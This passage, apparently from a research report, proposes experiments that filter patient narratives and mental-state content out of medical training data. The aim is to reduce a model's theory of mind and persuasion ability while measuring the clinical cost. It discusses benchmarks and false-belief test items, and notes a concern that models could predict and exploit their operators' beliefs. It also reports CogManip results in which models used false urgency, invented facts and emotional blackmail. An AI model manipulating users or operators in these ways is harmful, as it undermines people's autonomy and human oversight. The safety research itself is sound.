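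The largest losses of both kinds come when the filter removes motives and relationships. A doctor who knows why Mrs K. cut her dose might try a slow-release tablet, which tends to cause less dizziness, and would warn her about the risk of having a seizure while holding the baby. A doctor who sees only the coded events can't tell whether she skipped tablets or her body clears the drug unusually fast, so raising the prescribed dose would look reasonable, although it would make the dizziness she fears more likely.

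That step could be split in two. The daughter's false belief is the passage's best lesson in theory of mind, but it matters little for treatment except as a warning not to rely on her account, whereas Mrs K.'s own motive matters a great deal. A filter could first remove what relatives, nurses and other bystanders believe, and only later remove patients' reasons for doing things that affect their health. If many records are like this one, the early part of the trade-off curve would be much more favourable than the later part.

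The ladder removes mental content before the story form, so it never produces a list of beliefs without a story. The four-model experiment adds that version. The losses in the table assume accurate rewriting, and rewriting errors are a separate problem.

### What models learn from codes alone

Models trained on records like those in the bottom row already exist, and they can predict a lot. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the histories of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large research cohort. Each history was a sequence of diagnosis codes with the person's age at each diagnosis, along with their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The model has only 2.2 million parameters.

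The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who develops a disease than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across more than 1,000 diseases, Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.76, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. On Danish records, the average was 0.67 without further training. The model predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as common clinical risk scores, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c.

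Epic Systems, a company that makes health-record software, has trained far larger models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 115 billion coded events from 118 million patients. They generate possible futures for a patient one event at a time. The predicted risk of a stroke, for example, is the share of those futures that contain one. Across 78 tasks, they generally matched or beat models trained for each task, but not in predicting outcomes for patients with high blood fats.

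A later Epic model with 4.3 billion parameters also covers children and recorded deaths. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 for new asthma in children and 0.82 to 0.94 for death among adults in different care settings. The model's vocabulary of 14,704 tokens includes drug doses, test results and a flag for medicines that patients themselves reported. In the kidney case, such a record could show a patient-reported ibuprofen entry on the fourth day, but not why she waited.

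Codes also preserve some information about mental illness and behaviour. Delphi-2M's vocabulary includes mental disorders, and Shmatko and colleagues found that the model still linked one such diagnosis with others ten years later. Waxler and colleagues included predicting alcohol withdrawal among their tasks. A model can learn these patterns without representing what any patient believes, which is roughly what supporters of filtering hope for.

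The success of coded models does not show that medicine can do without narrative. A code for epilepsy exists because a doctor listened to someone describe a seizure. The models start from such conclusions, and their success does not show that a model could reach them itself. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, adds that coded records mix the course of a disease with coding habits, access to care and the behaviour of clinicians. Delphi-2M, for example, predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital record, and Shmatko and colleagues attribute some effects of this kind to gaps in the data. These studies also compare coded models mainly with risk scores and other models of structured data, and do not measure how much the same patients' written notes would add.

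Replacing words with codes can also make a model worse at clinical prediction for reasons unrelated to narrative. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) gave a pretrained language model coded hospital events written out in ordinary words, such as the name and value of a blood test, and it predicted death in intensive care with an AUC of 0.887. When they replaced the descriptions with new code tokens, which the model had never seen in pretraining, the AUC fell to 0.772. A different transformer trained on the codes alone reached 0.866, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

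None of those written-out events told a patient's story. The last step of the ladder therefore removes ordinary medical language as well as any remaining narrative, and an experimenter could easily confuse the two effects. A model trained only on codes also can't read a medical exam or a story about a false belief, so it can't be placed on the trade-off curve. Writing the coded events out in words would solve both problems.

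### Deciding how much to remove, and in what order

The same filter can have very different removal levels depending on what the experimenter counts. Suppose 1,000 case reports of 500 tokens each contain 2,000 statements about mental states, each 15 tokens long and all in 400 of the reports. A filter that deletes exactly these statements changes 40% of the documents and removes 6% of the tokens and 100% of the mental-state statements. Rathi and Radford set their removal levels by the share of tokens, which makes sense for medical vocabulary. For patient stories, the share of mental-state statements is closer to what the experimenter wants to vary, but publishing all three numbers would prevent misunderstandings.

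The order in which reports are removed matters too. In another invented collection, a tenth of the reports contain half of all mental-state statements, so dropping that tenth removes about five times as many statements as dropping a random tenth. Real text may be similarly uneven, since Johnson and colleagues found that average scores for perspective, emotion and thought were close to the bottom of the scale. Random removal also leaves some stories of every kind in the data. If a model needs only a modest number of examples, its theory of mind may hardly change until nearly all the stories are gone.

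Removing the most narrative reports first should produce an effect sooner, but it changes the mix of subjects. Reports on psychiatry, chronic pain and end-of-life care would probably go first. The model might then do worse on psychiatric questions simply because it was trained on less psychiatry. Ranking reports within each specialty and removing the same share from each would largely avoid this.

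Choosing documents by source is too crude. Johnson and colleagues found that documents from a single source varied 96% as much, on average, as documents in the whole collection, and documents on a single topic varied 92% as much. Their classifiers could help rank clinical text, but the researchers left scientific papers out of their sample, so an experimenter would first have to check the rankings against doctors' judgements of case reports.

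Training at several evenly spaced levels has a precedent. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes five models fine-tuned on sets of generated stories in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories had at least one question that required theory of mind. The models needed a high share of such stories to do well on a separate theory-of-mind test. These stories were generated to train theory of mind, so patient narratives will probably have a weaker effect.

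Finally, the experimenter has to decide what replaces the deleted text. If nothing does, the filtered model trains on less data, and any drop in its scores could come from that. Keeping the number of tokens equal creates a different problem when the filter shortens each case. Mrs K.'s original passage has about 110 words and the fixed schema about 23, so the same number of tokens would cover nearly five times as many patients in schema form. Clinical scores might rise because the model had seen more cases of epilepsy, even if narrative was useful.

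No single choice avoids both problems, so running two comparisons is best. One keeps the number of tokens equal by adding more cases filtered the same way. The other keeps the patients the same and replaces the removed text with text that has little to do with medicine or people, such as descriptions of machinery. If clinical ability falls in both, the loss of narrative is a more plausible explanation than a change in the amount of data or the number of patients.

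### Novels, forums and fine-tuning

Filtering only clinical text may barely affect theory of mind, mainly because the model would still learn from novels and forums. Johnson and colleagues found that Reddit posts and the old books in Project Gutenberg scored high on inner perspective, while Wikipedia scored low. Even a few patient narratives missed by the filter could also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short passages scattered through them.

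Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) is the closest thing to an experiment that removes fiction. The two literary scholars trained two copies of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on 2 billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On new Wikipedia articles, the copy trained partly on novels was slightly worse overall, with 63% of missing words correct against 65% for the Wikipedia-only copy, but it was better at predicting "know", "want", "could", "would" and several personal pronouns. On unseen novels, it got 66% right, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia-only copy.

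This fits the idea that fiction teaches models about minds, but the evidence is weak. Prediction also improved for "scorer" and the pound sign, which have little to do with beliefs or motives. Predicting "want" in a sentence is much easier than working out what someone wants. Roland and So did not test theory of mind, and no published experiment seems to have tested it after removing novels or forums from pretraining.

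Filtering only the fine-tuning data would probably come too late for theory of mind, as it would for medical knowledge. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two model families at many points in training. Models succeeded on false-belief questions only if they were large enough and were trained on enough data, and this ability appeared relatively late in pretraining. Fine-tuning helped most on the most revealing questions, in which the text only implies that a character has a false belief, so the fine-tuning data needs filtering too.

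An experiment should therefore vary both the narrative content in clinical text and the text about people in the rest of the corpus. This takes four models: one trained with both kinds of text, one with neither, and two with only one kind each. If theory of mind falls only in the model trained with neither, patient stories and general social text can substitute for each other, and filtering the medical records alone won't reduce the ability. If it also falls when only the patient stories are removed, models learn something from clinical text that they don't get from novels and forums. A developer could then reduce the ability while keeping the general text that helps a medical model understand its users' questions.

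## Measuring what is lost in clinical ability

Clinical loss, the vertical axis of the trade-off curve, covers several skills that filtering could affect very differently. In the kidney case, recall means knowing that ibuprofen blocks prostaglandin production. Diagnosis means working out from a written account that the painkillers injured the kidneys, and management means stopping them and choosing a safer alternative. Taking a history means getting the woman to mention the ibuprofen. Talking to her means explaining what happened without sounding like the relatives who watched her for signs of addiction.

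Removing patient stories will probably do little harm to recall, because textbooks and guidelines contain the same pharmacology. History-taking and talking to patients are more at risk, and the most popular tests barely measure them. An experimenter who relied on those tests could conclude that filtering did no harm even if it had damaged these skills.

### What each kind of test measures

Loss on medical text is the easiest measure to compute, and it mostly reflects recall. A model trained without patient stories will have a higher loss on case reports, even if it has learned just as much medicine, because it has had less training on that style of writing. Guidelines and pharmacology articles mostly avoid this problem. An experimenter can also average the loss over medical terms alone, such as the name of the drug in a sentence about what injured the kidneys.

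Multiple-choice exams test recall, diagnosis and management. MedQA gives the model a finished case and usually five options. MedXpertQA is harder, and its text version has ten options. When a question mentions a patient's ibuprofen use, someone has already asked about it, so the question doesn't test whether the model would have asked.

Some tests don't give the model a list of answers to choose from. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut published case reports off before the diagnosis and had the model name the disease. A second language model checked the answer. They also measured reasoning recall, the share of the doctors' stated reasons that appear in the model's reasoning. Reasoning recall is useful for a filtering experiment because a model trained on filtered data might still reach the right diagnosis while considering fewer alternatives.

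Rubrics can also cover conversation. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication quality, contextual understanding and instruction-following. GPT-4.1 checks the model's reply in each conversation against the criteria for that conversation.

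In an invented example, a woman writes that her ankles are swollen and that she takes "something" for her back. A reply earns 7 points for asking what she takes and how often, 5 for telling her to see a doctor urgently, and 3 for explaining the risk without blame. A reply that does only the first two scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. The weights determine how much a loss of tact lowers the score. Length also affects the score, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. If filtering makes a model terse, its score may fall even if its clinical knowledge is unchanged.

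Only a simulated consultation tests history-taking directly. An actor or a second language model plays the patient from a script and reveals each fact only when the model being tested asks for it. A script for the kidney case could have the patient deny taking any medicines at first, and admit to the ibuprofen only if the model asks again and explains why the answer matters. The experimenter would record whether the model gets the patient to mention the drug, how many questions it needs and what it diagnoses. If a language model plays the patient, the experimenter should use the same one to test every filtered and unfiltered model. The script should also fix how the patient talks, because Singh found that models already do worse when patients tell a case in their own voice.

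### Scores near the ceiling and near the floor

A test can't show much loss if both models score near 100% or near chance. The strongest models already score close to the maximum on MedQA. Wu and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPT-4o, now an old model, had already passed 90%.

Testing conditions can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports MedQA scores of only 87.4% for the newer GPT-5 and 48.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lower than a medical model with 3 billion parameters. The paper's general settings limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and a simple program extracted the chosen letter, so some answers may have been cut off or written in a format the program couldn't read. Filtering could also change the length or format of a model's answers, and an experimenter might mistake the lower score for lost medical knowledge.

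Scores on MedXpertQA have more room to rise. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Text evaluation on MedXpertQA Text Only* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 78.2% and MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model, at 21.8%. The high scores may be inflated. Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, wrote 200 new questions in the style of the exam's image-based version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the original questions and 64.7% on the new ones, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 79.8% to 64.1%. Either the original questions had leaked into training data or the new ones are harder.

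The versions of HealthBench differ greatly in how much room they leave for improvement. A chart from OpenAI puts GPT-4o at 32.0% and the later o3 at 59.8% on the full test. On the Consensus version, which keeps only criteria that at least two doctors validated, the same models scored 88.7% and 92.8%, so the gap between them shrank from 27.8 points to 4.1. In June 2026, the highest length-adjusted score on the full test was 57.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol led the Hard version with 33.1%, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench*.

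Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that doctors bring to a model. The best system they tested, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, outperformed specialists who had web access and unlimited time. Vellum, an AI software company, reports more recent scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. But LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Fable 5 at 66.0%, and LLM Reference warns that OpenAI and Anthropic score the test in ways that aren't comparable. A five-point gap between scoring methods could easily exceed the effect of filtering, so every model on a trade-off curve needs the same judge and scoring rules.

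The models in a filtering experiment will be much weaker than the best models, because the experimenter has to train many of them. Scores close to chance are therefore a bigger problem than scores close to the maximum. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and public training data. It scored 12.3% on MedXpertQA, where guessing gives 10%, which leaves almost no room to measure a loss. It scored 60.6% on MedQA, where guessing gives 20%. MedQA is therefore the better choice for a model of this size, even though it is too easy for the best models. Even smaller models may need the loss measures, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored at chance on MedQA.

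### What happened when researchers removed clinical vignettes

*Fully Open Meditron* also contains the closest thing to an experiment that removes patient narratives and measures clinical ability. Its medical training data had four parts, and the researchers fine-tuned Apertus-70B on all four, then again leaving out one part at a time. One part consisted of 24,465 clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient or a doctor's question about a patient. A language model wrote them in imitation of cases written by doctors.

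In the table, the medical average covers MedQA, HealthBench and three other tests. The win rate is the share of open-ended cases in which a language model rated the new model's answer above the original Apertus answer, with ties counted as half. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Part left out | Tokens removed | MedQA | HealthBench | Medical average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
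| Nothing | 0 | 68.58% | 51.86% | 53.77% | 79.6% |
| Public exam and consumer questions | 43.9 million | 65.12% | 40.22% | 49.74% | 73.4% |
| Synthetic exam questions | 70.4 million | 66.46% | 51.95% | 52.69% | 78.7% |
| Questions based on guidelines | 12.5 million | 69.60% | 52.22% | 54.34% | 78.7% |
| Synthetic vignettes | 23 million | 69.91% | 51.39% | 53.69% | 75.5% |

Leaving out the vignettes barely changed the medical average and slightly raised the MedQA score. But the win rate fell by 4.1 points, about 14% of the model's 29.6-point lead over an even split. On a trade-off curve, removing the vignettes would look like a small improvement in clinical ability if the vertical axis were the MedQA score, but a moderate loss if it were the win rate.

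The rise on MedQA is probably noise, since it amounts to 17 of 1,273 questions and the paper gives a margin of error of 2.6 points on each score. The win rate is based on 12,602 comparisons, so sampling error alone can't easily explain a drop of 4.1 points, although differences between training runs might. Removing the same data lowered the win rates of three other base models by 5.5, 2.4 and 0.3 points.

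The smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the drop well either. An ideal experiment would include a control model trained with the same amount of non-narrative text removed. The row for synthetic exam questions is a rough substitute. Removing those questions cut three times as many tokens as removing the vignettes, but the win rate fell by only 0.9 points.

A more serious problem is that the vignettes resemble the test cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated the vignettes from the training portion of a collection of doctors' cases, and drew the open-ended test cases from the same collection. The vignettes may simply have taught the model to answer that kind of prompt. Without them, the score on HealthBench, which is also open-ended but comes from elsewhere, fell by only half a point. The score on a general test of following instructions fell from 41.0% to 33.5%, so part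 of the lower win rate may reflect worse instruction following rather than less clinical ability.

The choice of language model to judge the answers is another weak point. Across eight judges, the full model's win rate ranged from 73.2% to 93.7%, a difference much larger than the effect of the vignettes. The paper is also inconsistent about which judge produced the 79.6% figure. The results table lists a large Qwen model, but the appendix attributes the figure to a smaller one and gives 87.7% for the large one.

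The judge was also least sensitive to harmlessness and communication, where a filtered model might do worst. On a five-point scale, doctors rated the answers they preferred 0.76 points higher for harmlessness and 0.66 points higher for communication. The corresponding gaps in the judge's ratings were 0.03 and 0.24. A filtered model could therefore become noticeably worse at talking to patients with little effect on its win rate.

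The experiment also removed very little narrative content in the sense used here. The instructions for the vignettes specified a clear timeline and travel history, but not beliefs or motives. Two other parts of the training data that contained patient scenarios were kept. Since this was fine-tuning, Apertus had also already been trained on a great deal of text about people. The results are therefore little evidence of how much clinical ability a model would lose if its pretraining data were filtered.

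Any single benchmark could badly misrepresent how much clinical ability filtering removes, because two clinical measures can diverge widely. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a different language model write the answers for training, the MedQA score rose from 68.6% to 73.1% while the win rate fell from 79.6% to 41.7%. An older medical model, Llama-3.1-70B-Meditron, scored 84.6% on MedQA, but the judge preferred the new Apertus model's open-ended answers 96.6% of the time.

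### Whether case reports help through their stories or their reasoning

Case reports contain a patient's story and the doctors' reasoning about it. If models learn diagnosis mainly from the reasoning, a filter could remove much of the story with little loss of clinical ability.

Wu and colleagues show that case reports are useful for training. They began with 98,994 open-access reports and kept those with a clear discussion of alternative diagnoses. The final collection had 14,489 cases, and they trained on 13,092 of them. A language model extracted the doctors' reasons as a list, and the model being trained joined the items into continuous text. That model then learned to produce this reasoning and the diagnosis when given the case.

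After this training, Llama-3.1-8B diagnosed 27.8% of test cases correctly on one attempt, up from 16.1%. With ten attempts, the share it got right at least once rose from 33.2% to 47.9%. The model also improved on 302 difficult hospital cases from a different source. The paper's abstract gives average relative gains across three models of 29% in accuracy and 41% in reasoning recall, but its results table implies that these figures are swapped, with about 41% for accuracy over ten attempts and 29% for recall.

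The experiment never removed the story while keeping the reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. But the method seems to favour reasoning, because in fine-tuning of this kind the model usually learns to predict only the answer, with the patient's story as input. Even the paper's psychiatric example depends little on what the patient believed. A man with a liver transplant became psychotic, and his doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out physical causes: a return of his copper disorder, a side effect of his transplant drug, and drug use or another illness.

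Shen and colleagues got similar benefits without case reports. They extracted recommendations from 841 clinical guidelines and turned them into 2,793 small computer programs. For example, a program might advise against ibuprofen when a measure of kidney function is below 30. They ran each program on invented patients to generate questions with known answers. In some questions, they changed one fact about the patient and asked how the recommendation would change.

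A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these questions improved from 32.7% to 41.4% on the puzzles from *MedCaseReasoning* and from 73.2% to 80.1% on MedQA. Training the same base model to continue the raw text of guidelines lowered its scores to 28.9% and 65.0%. The raw-text training may have hurt partly because it taught the model to write guidelines instead of answering questions. Even so, the comparison suggests that practice in making decisions matters more than exposure to medical prose.

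These results make it more plausible that a model can learn diagnosis without many patient stories. They aren't conclusive, because both base models had already had ordinary pretraining, which probably included thousands of case reports. The guideline questions may have taught the model to use what it had already learned from those reports.

A direct test, proposed here, would pretrain three models on different versions of the same reports. The first version would be complete, and the second would keep the doctors' reasoning but remove patients' beliefs, feelings and motives. The third would keep the patients' stories and the final diagnosis but remove the reasoning. If the second model matched the first on diagnosis and the third did worse, that would mean diagnostic ability comes mostly from the reasoning.

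The second version would be tricky to write, since doctors' reasoning is also about beliefs. "We suspected an infection until the cultures came back negative" describes a false belief and how the doctors corrected it. A classifier trained to find mental states would probably flag this sentence, even though it doesn't tell the patient's story and so isn't narrative content as defined here. Deleting it would remove useful clinical reasoning. Rewriting it as "negative cultures make infection unlikely" would keep the inference without mentioning the doctors.

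### When both axes measure the same thing

Some clinical questions require the same understanding of people that the horizontal axis measures, such as how to get valid consent from a frightened patient or why someone has stopped taking her tablets. If filtering makes a model worse at these questions, its clinical score falls even if its knowledge of the body is intact.

The size of this effect depends on the test. Let *w* be the share of items that require understanding someone's beliefs or motives. Then

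$$\text{measured clinical loss} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{other}} + w\,L_{\text{people}},$$

where the two *L* terms are the losses on the remaining items and on the items about people. Suppose filtering costs 2 points on the former and 30 on the latter. A test on which 5% of items are about people would show a loss of 3.4 points. A test on which 40% are about people would show a loss of 13.2 points for the same model. One experimenter would call the filter cheap and the other would call it expensive.

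The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the HealthBench test, can report scores by type of criterion and by theme, although this option is off by default. These categories are only a rough guide to whether a criterion tests clinical ability or the ability to model people. A criterion on communication may only require plain words, while one on completeness may require the model to realise that a patient is hiding something. Licensing exams also mix the two abilities, because they include some questions on ethics and on what a doctor should say.

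Evidence from psychiatry, where one would expect clinical ability and the ability to model people to overlap, is mixed. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) had 25 open models rate transcripts of 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients on a standard depression scale with ten items, each scored from 0 to 6, and compared their scores with those of trained raters. It concluded that concrete, behavioural items are easier to rate than subjective, emotional ones. Some results for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, one of the best models, fit that conclusion, with an average error of 0.50 points for reduced appetite and 0.89 for inability to feel. Others did not, as the error was 0.92 for reduced sleep, which is fairly concrete, and only 0.58 for suicidal thoughts.

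Part of this pattern comes from how common each symptom was. The patient's appetite was normal in 68% of interviews, so a program that always answered 0 would have an average error of only about 0.90, and the model's error was 44% lower than that. For suicidal thoughts, the best constant answer has an average error of about 1.53, and the model's error was 62% lower. Measured against a constant guess, the model was better at rating suicidal thoughts than appetite.

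A likely reason is that interviewers ask about suicidal thoughts directly and patients answer. The model then has to find and grade a stated thought, which requires much less theory of mind than inferring one. An item can therefore be about a mental state without testing whether the model can infer it.

An item can also mention a personal trait that the model doesn't need. Shen and colleagues reproduce the case of a woman with fluid under her retina and a "type-A behavioral pattern", meaning driven and impatient. Doctors have long associated her disease, central serous chorioretinopathy, with that personality type. Their model diagnosed it correctly, and its written reasoning relied on the eye examination without mentioning her personality. Searching test items for psychological words would have put this one in the wrong group.

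Labelling every item by what its answer requires is a better solution. The scheme proposed here has three labels, shown with invented questions about the kidney case:

| Label | Example question |
|---|---|
| No belief or motive needed | Which substances does ibuprofen stop the kidney from producing? |
| Belief or motive stated | She says she fears that doctors will think she is an addict. How should the doctor ask about painkillers? |
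| Belief or motive inferred | She glances at her brother before saying that she takes no medicines. What should the doctor do next? |

At least two doctors should label the items independently, before anyone sees the models' scores. For HealthBench, they should label each criterion separately, because one conversation can contain all three kinds. Items that depend on a patient's circumstances need a separate tag. A narrative filter would remove facts such as whether someone lives alone or can afford a drug, even though these are not beliefs, and hospital staff often record them only in free-text notes. ER-Reason, a test of emergency-department reasoning built from patient records at a large academic medical centre, gives models such notes. Shen and colleagues used only its final-diagnosis task, but a task about discharge plans would depend much more on these facts.

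The experimenter should plot a separate curve for each label. The first curve shows most clearly how much medicine a model loses when it learns less about people. The other two still belong in the results, because software that misses a hidden painkiller harms the patient whether the failure is one of clinical ability or of modeling people. A developer whose model will interview patients would need to take a steep third curve seriously, though one building a tool to interpret laboratory results could reasonably ignore it.

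Existing exams probably contain too few questions that depend on a person's beliefs or motives to measure this loss. If 5% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions were of this kind, there would be about 64. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way, wide enough to hide a substantial loss. With 600 such questions, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, but doctors would have to write several hundred new ones.

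## Measuring theory of mind, persuasion and user modelling

The ability to model people, the horizontal axis of the trade-off curve, is harder to measure than clinical ability, the vertical axis. How far a conversation has moved someone's opinion can't be checked against an answer key, as an answer about ibuprofen and the kidneys can. Measurement is harder still in small models, because they are often bad at reasoning about people even without filtering.

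### Where David thinks the wine is

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models derive from the false-belief task, which psychologists devised in the 1980s for young children. A child watches one person put an object away and leave, then watches another person move it. The experimenter asks the child where the first person will look for it. Children develop the ability to answer correctly between the ages of about four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann's overview of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

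Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave a written version of the task to 41 open-weight models. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". A reader who tracks David's belief will finish the sentence with "garage". In the true-belief version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so the right word is "fridge".

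The model doesn't have to answer a question. The experimenter compares the probabilities it assigns to the two words:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln p(\text{garage}) - \ln p(\text{fridge}).$$

In a hypothetical example, a model that gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10 in the false-belief version has log odds of 1.10, which counts as correct. If it gives "garage" 0.10 and "fridge" 0.40 in the true-belief version, where David sees the move, its log odds are −1.39, which is also correct. The gap of about 2.5 measures how much the model's prediction depends on what David saw.

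The test has 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, or 192 passages. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence mentions what he thinks or where he looks, which place the passage names first, and which it names last. Every passage names each place twice, so a model can't succeed by counting words.

Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) gave reliably different log odds depending on what the character had seen. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%, and the 613 people who took the test scored 82.7%. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy, though some models larger than the best one scored lower.

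Losses from filtering would be hard to detect in these models, because the average one scores only 6.4 points above chance. With 192 passages, the 95% margin of error on a score near 56% is about 7 points either way, and probably more because versions of one scenario resemble each other. Filtering could remove half of the measured ability without a detectable drop in the score. The experiment needs many more scenarios and a model large enough to pass some of them when trained on unfiltered data.

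The log odds help somewhat, because they can change before any answer flips from right to wrong. Across all 41 models, letting the character see the move lowered the log odds by 1.5 on average, dividing the odds of the original place by about 4.5. If filtering halved that shift, the factor would fall to about 2.1, and an experimenter might detect that change even if accuracy stayed the same.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the original place when the sentence said that a character "thinks" something than when it said where he looks. A likely reason is that writers often use "thinks" when the thought is wrong. A model that has learned this pattern will do well on false-belief passages without keeping track of who saw what, but correspondingly badly on true-belief passages. Using equal numbers of both keeps the pattern from raising the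 model's overall score, as it would in a test with only false-belief passages.

### What a false-belief score measures

Small changes to a familiar story can make a model answer incorrectly. Keller and Eisenmann describe a well-known case in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, correctly predicted that this person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

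One reply is that the model fails because it has learned about transparent plastic only from text and doesn't understand that people can see through the bag. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of these errors disappeared when researchers spelled out what transparency implies. A clinical experiment could just as easily mistake missing knowledge for poor theory of mind. A filtered model might predict that a patient under general anaesthetic knows what the surgeon said, because filtering removed some of what it would have learned about anaesthesia. Its theory-of-mind score would then fall because it lacks medical knowledge. Asking the model separately whether the patient could hear anything would expose the mistake.

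Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about these results partly because they mean different things by theory of mind. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and touches its own head. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, but this would not show that the robot recognises itself.

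For a developer worried about manipulation, whether a model can reliably predict its operators' beliefs matters more than how it does so, because it could exploit those predictions either way. But a trick that works only on published test stories wouldn't help it predict what operators believe, and filtering could remove the trick while leaving the real ability intact. The classic false-belief story appears all over the internet, along with explanations of the right answer. A filter for text about people might delete many of these pages, and the model's score would then fall because the test had become unfamiliar. The experimenter therefore needs stories that no model has seen.

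*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes StorySim, a program that writes such stories. The experimenter specifies the characters, a map of rooms and a few key events, and the program fills in the rest at random. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on the classic story. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program.

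StorySim also has control questions that need no theory of mind. It pairs a question about where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is with a control about where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both have the same answer, but a reader can answer the control by searching the story for an event. Another version replaces the characters with objects that someone moves around. All the models in this comparison, which included GPT-5.4 and several Qwen 3.5 models from 2026, did worse on the belief question than on the control about people. GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4 by only 9 points on the belief question. Stronger models have come out since, so these results don't show the limit of what language models can do.

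In a filtering experiment, the controls would help show why the belief score fell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtering lowers the belief score from 70% to 50% and the control score from 90% to 72%. Most of the fall in the belief score would then probably come from the model losing track of who went where, which would also make it worse at reading clinical notes.

These comparisons used stories of 100 events, a length that makes some failures hard to interpret. In the harder tasks, GPT-4 often replied that it lacked enough information, while R1 sometimes ran out of room while reconstructing the plot. Hu and colleagues warn that tests built to trip models up can measure general reasoning instead. A small filtered model would probably fail on 100-event stories for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, so stories of five or ten events are a better choice.

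### Persuasion that a judge rates

Many tests of persuasion don't involve a person. They have a judge, usually another language model, rate how manipulative or convincing a conversation looks.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way. Each model had a four-turn conversation in each of 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone on how to invest a pension. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o scored each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10, including false urgency, invented facts and emotional blackmail. Four models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150.

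The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. Averaged by model and type of scenario, these ratings had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation scores. This correlation may overstate how well manipulation works, because the same judge produced both ratings from the same conversation. It may have rated resistance lower when the conversation contained emotional blackmail, even if the user did not give in. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user may lack the irrationality and emotional swings of a real one. They also had people annotate 1,680 conversations, but these people too were rating a simulated user.

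Such a score is also a problem for the trade-off curve because it measures how often a model manipulates, which depends on its instructions and safety training as well as its ability. GPT-5.4 was one of the most capable models in the comparison but did not have one of the four highest scores. In a separate test, its effect on the simulated user barely changed when the researchers instructed it to push for an outcome. A developer who filters data wants to know how persuasive a model can be, so the instructions should tell every model to persuade, and fine-tuning should not teach some of them to refuse.

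### Persuasion that changes beliefs

Surveying people before and after a conversation gives much better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The effect of persuasion is the difference from that group.

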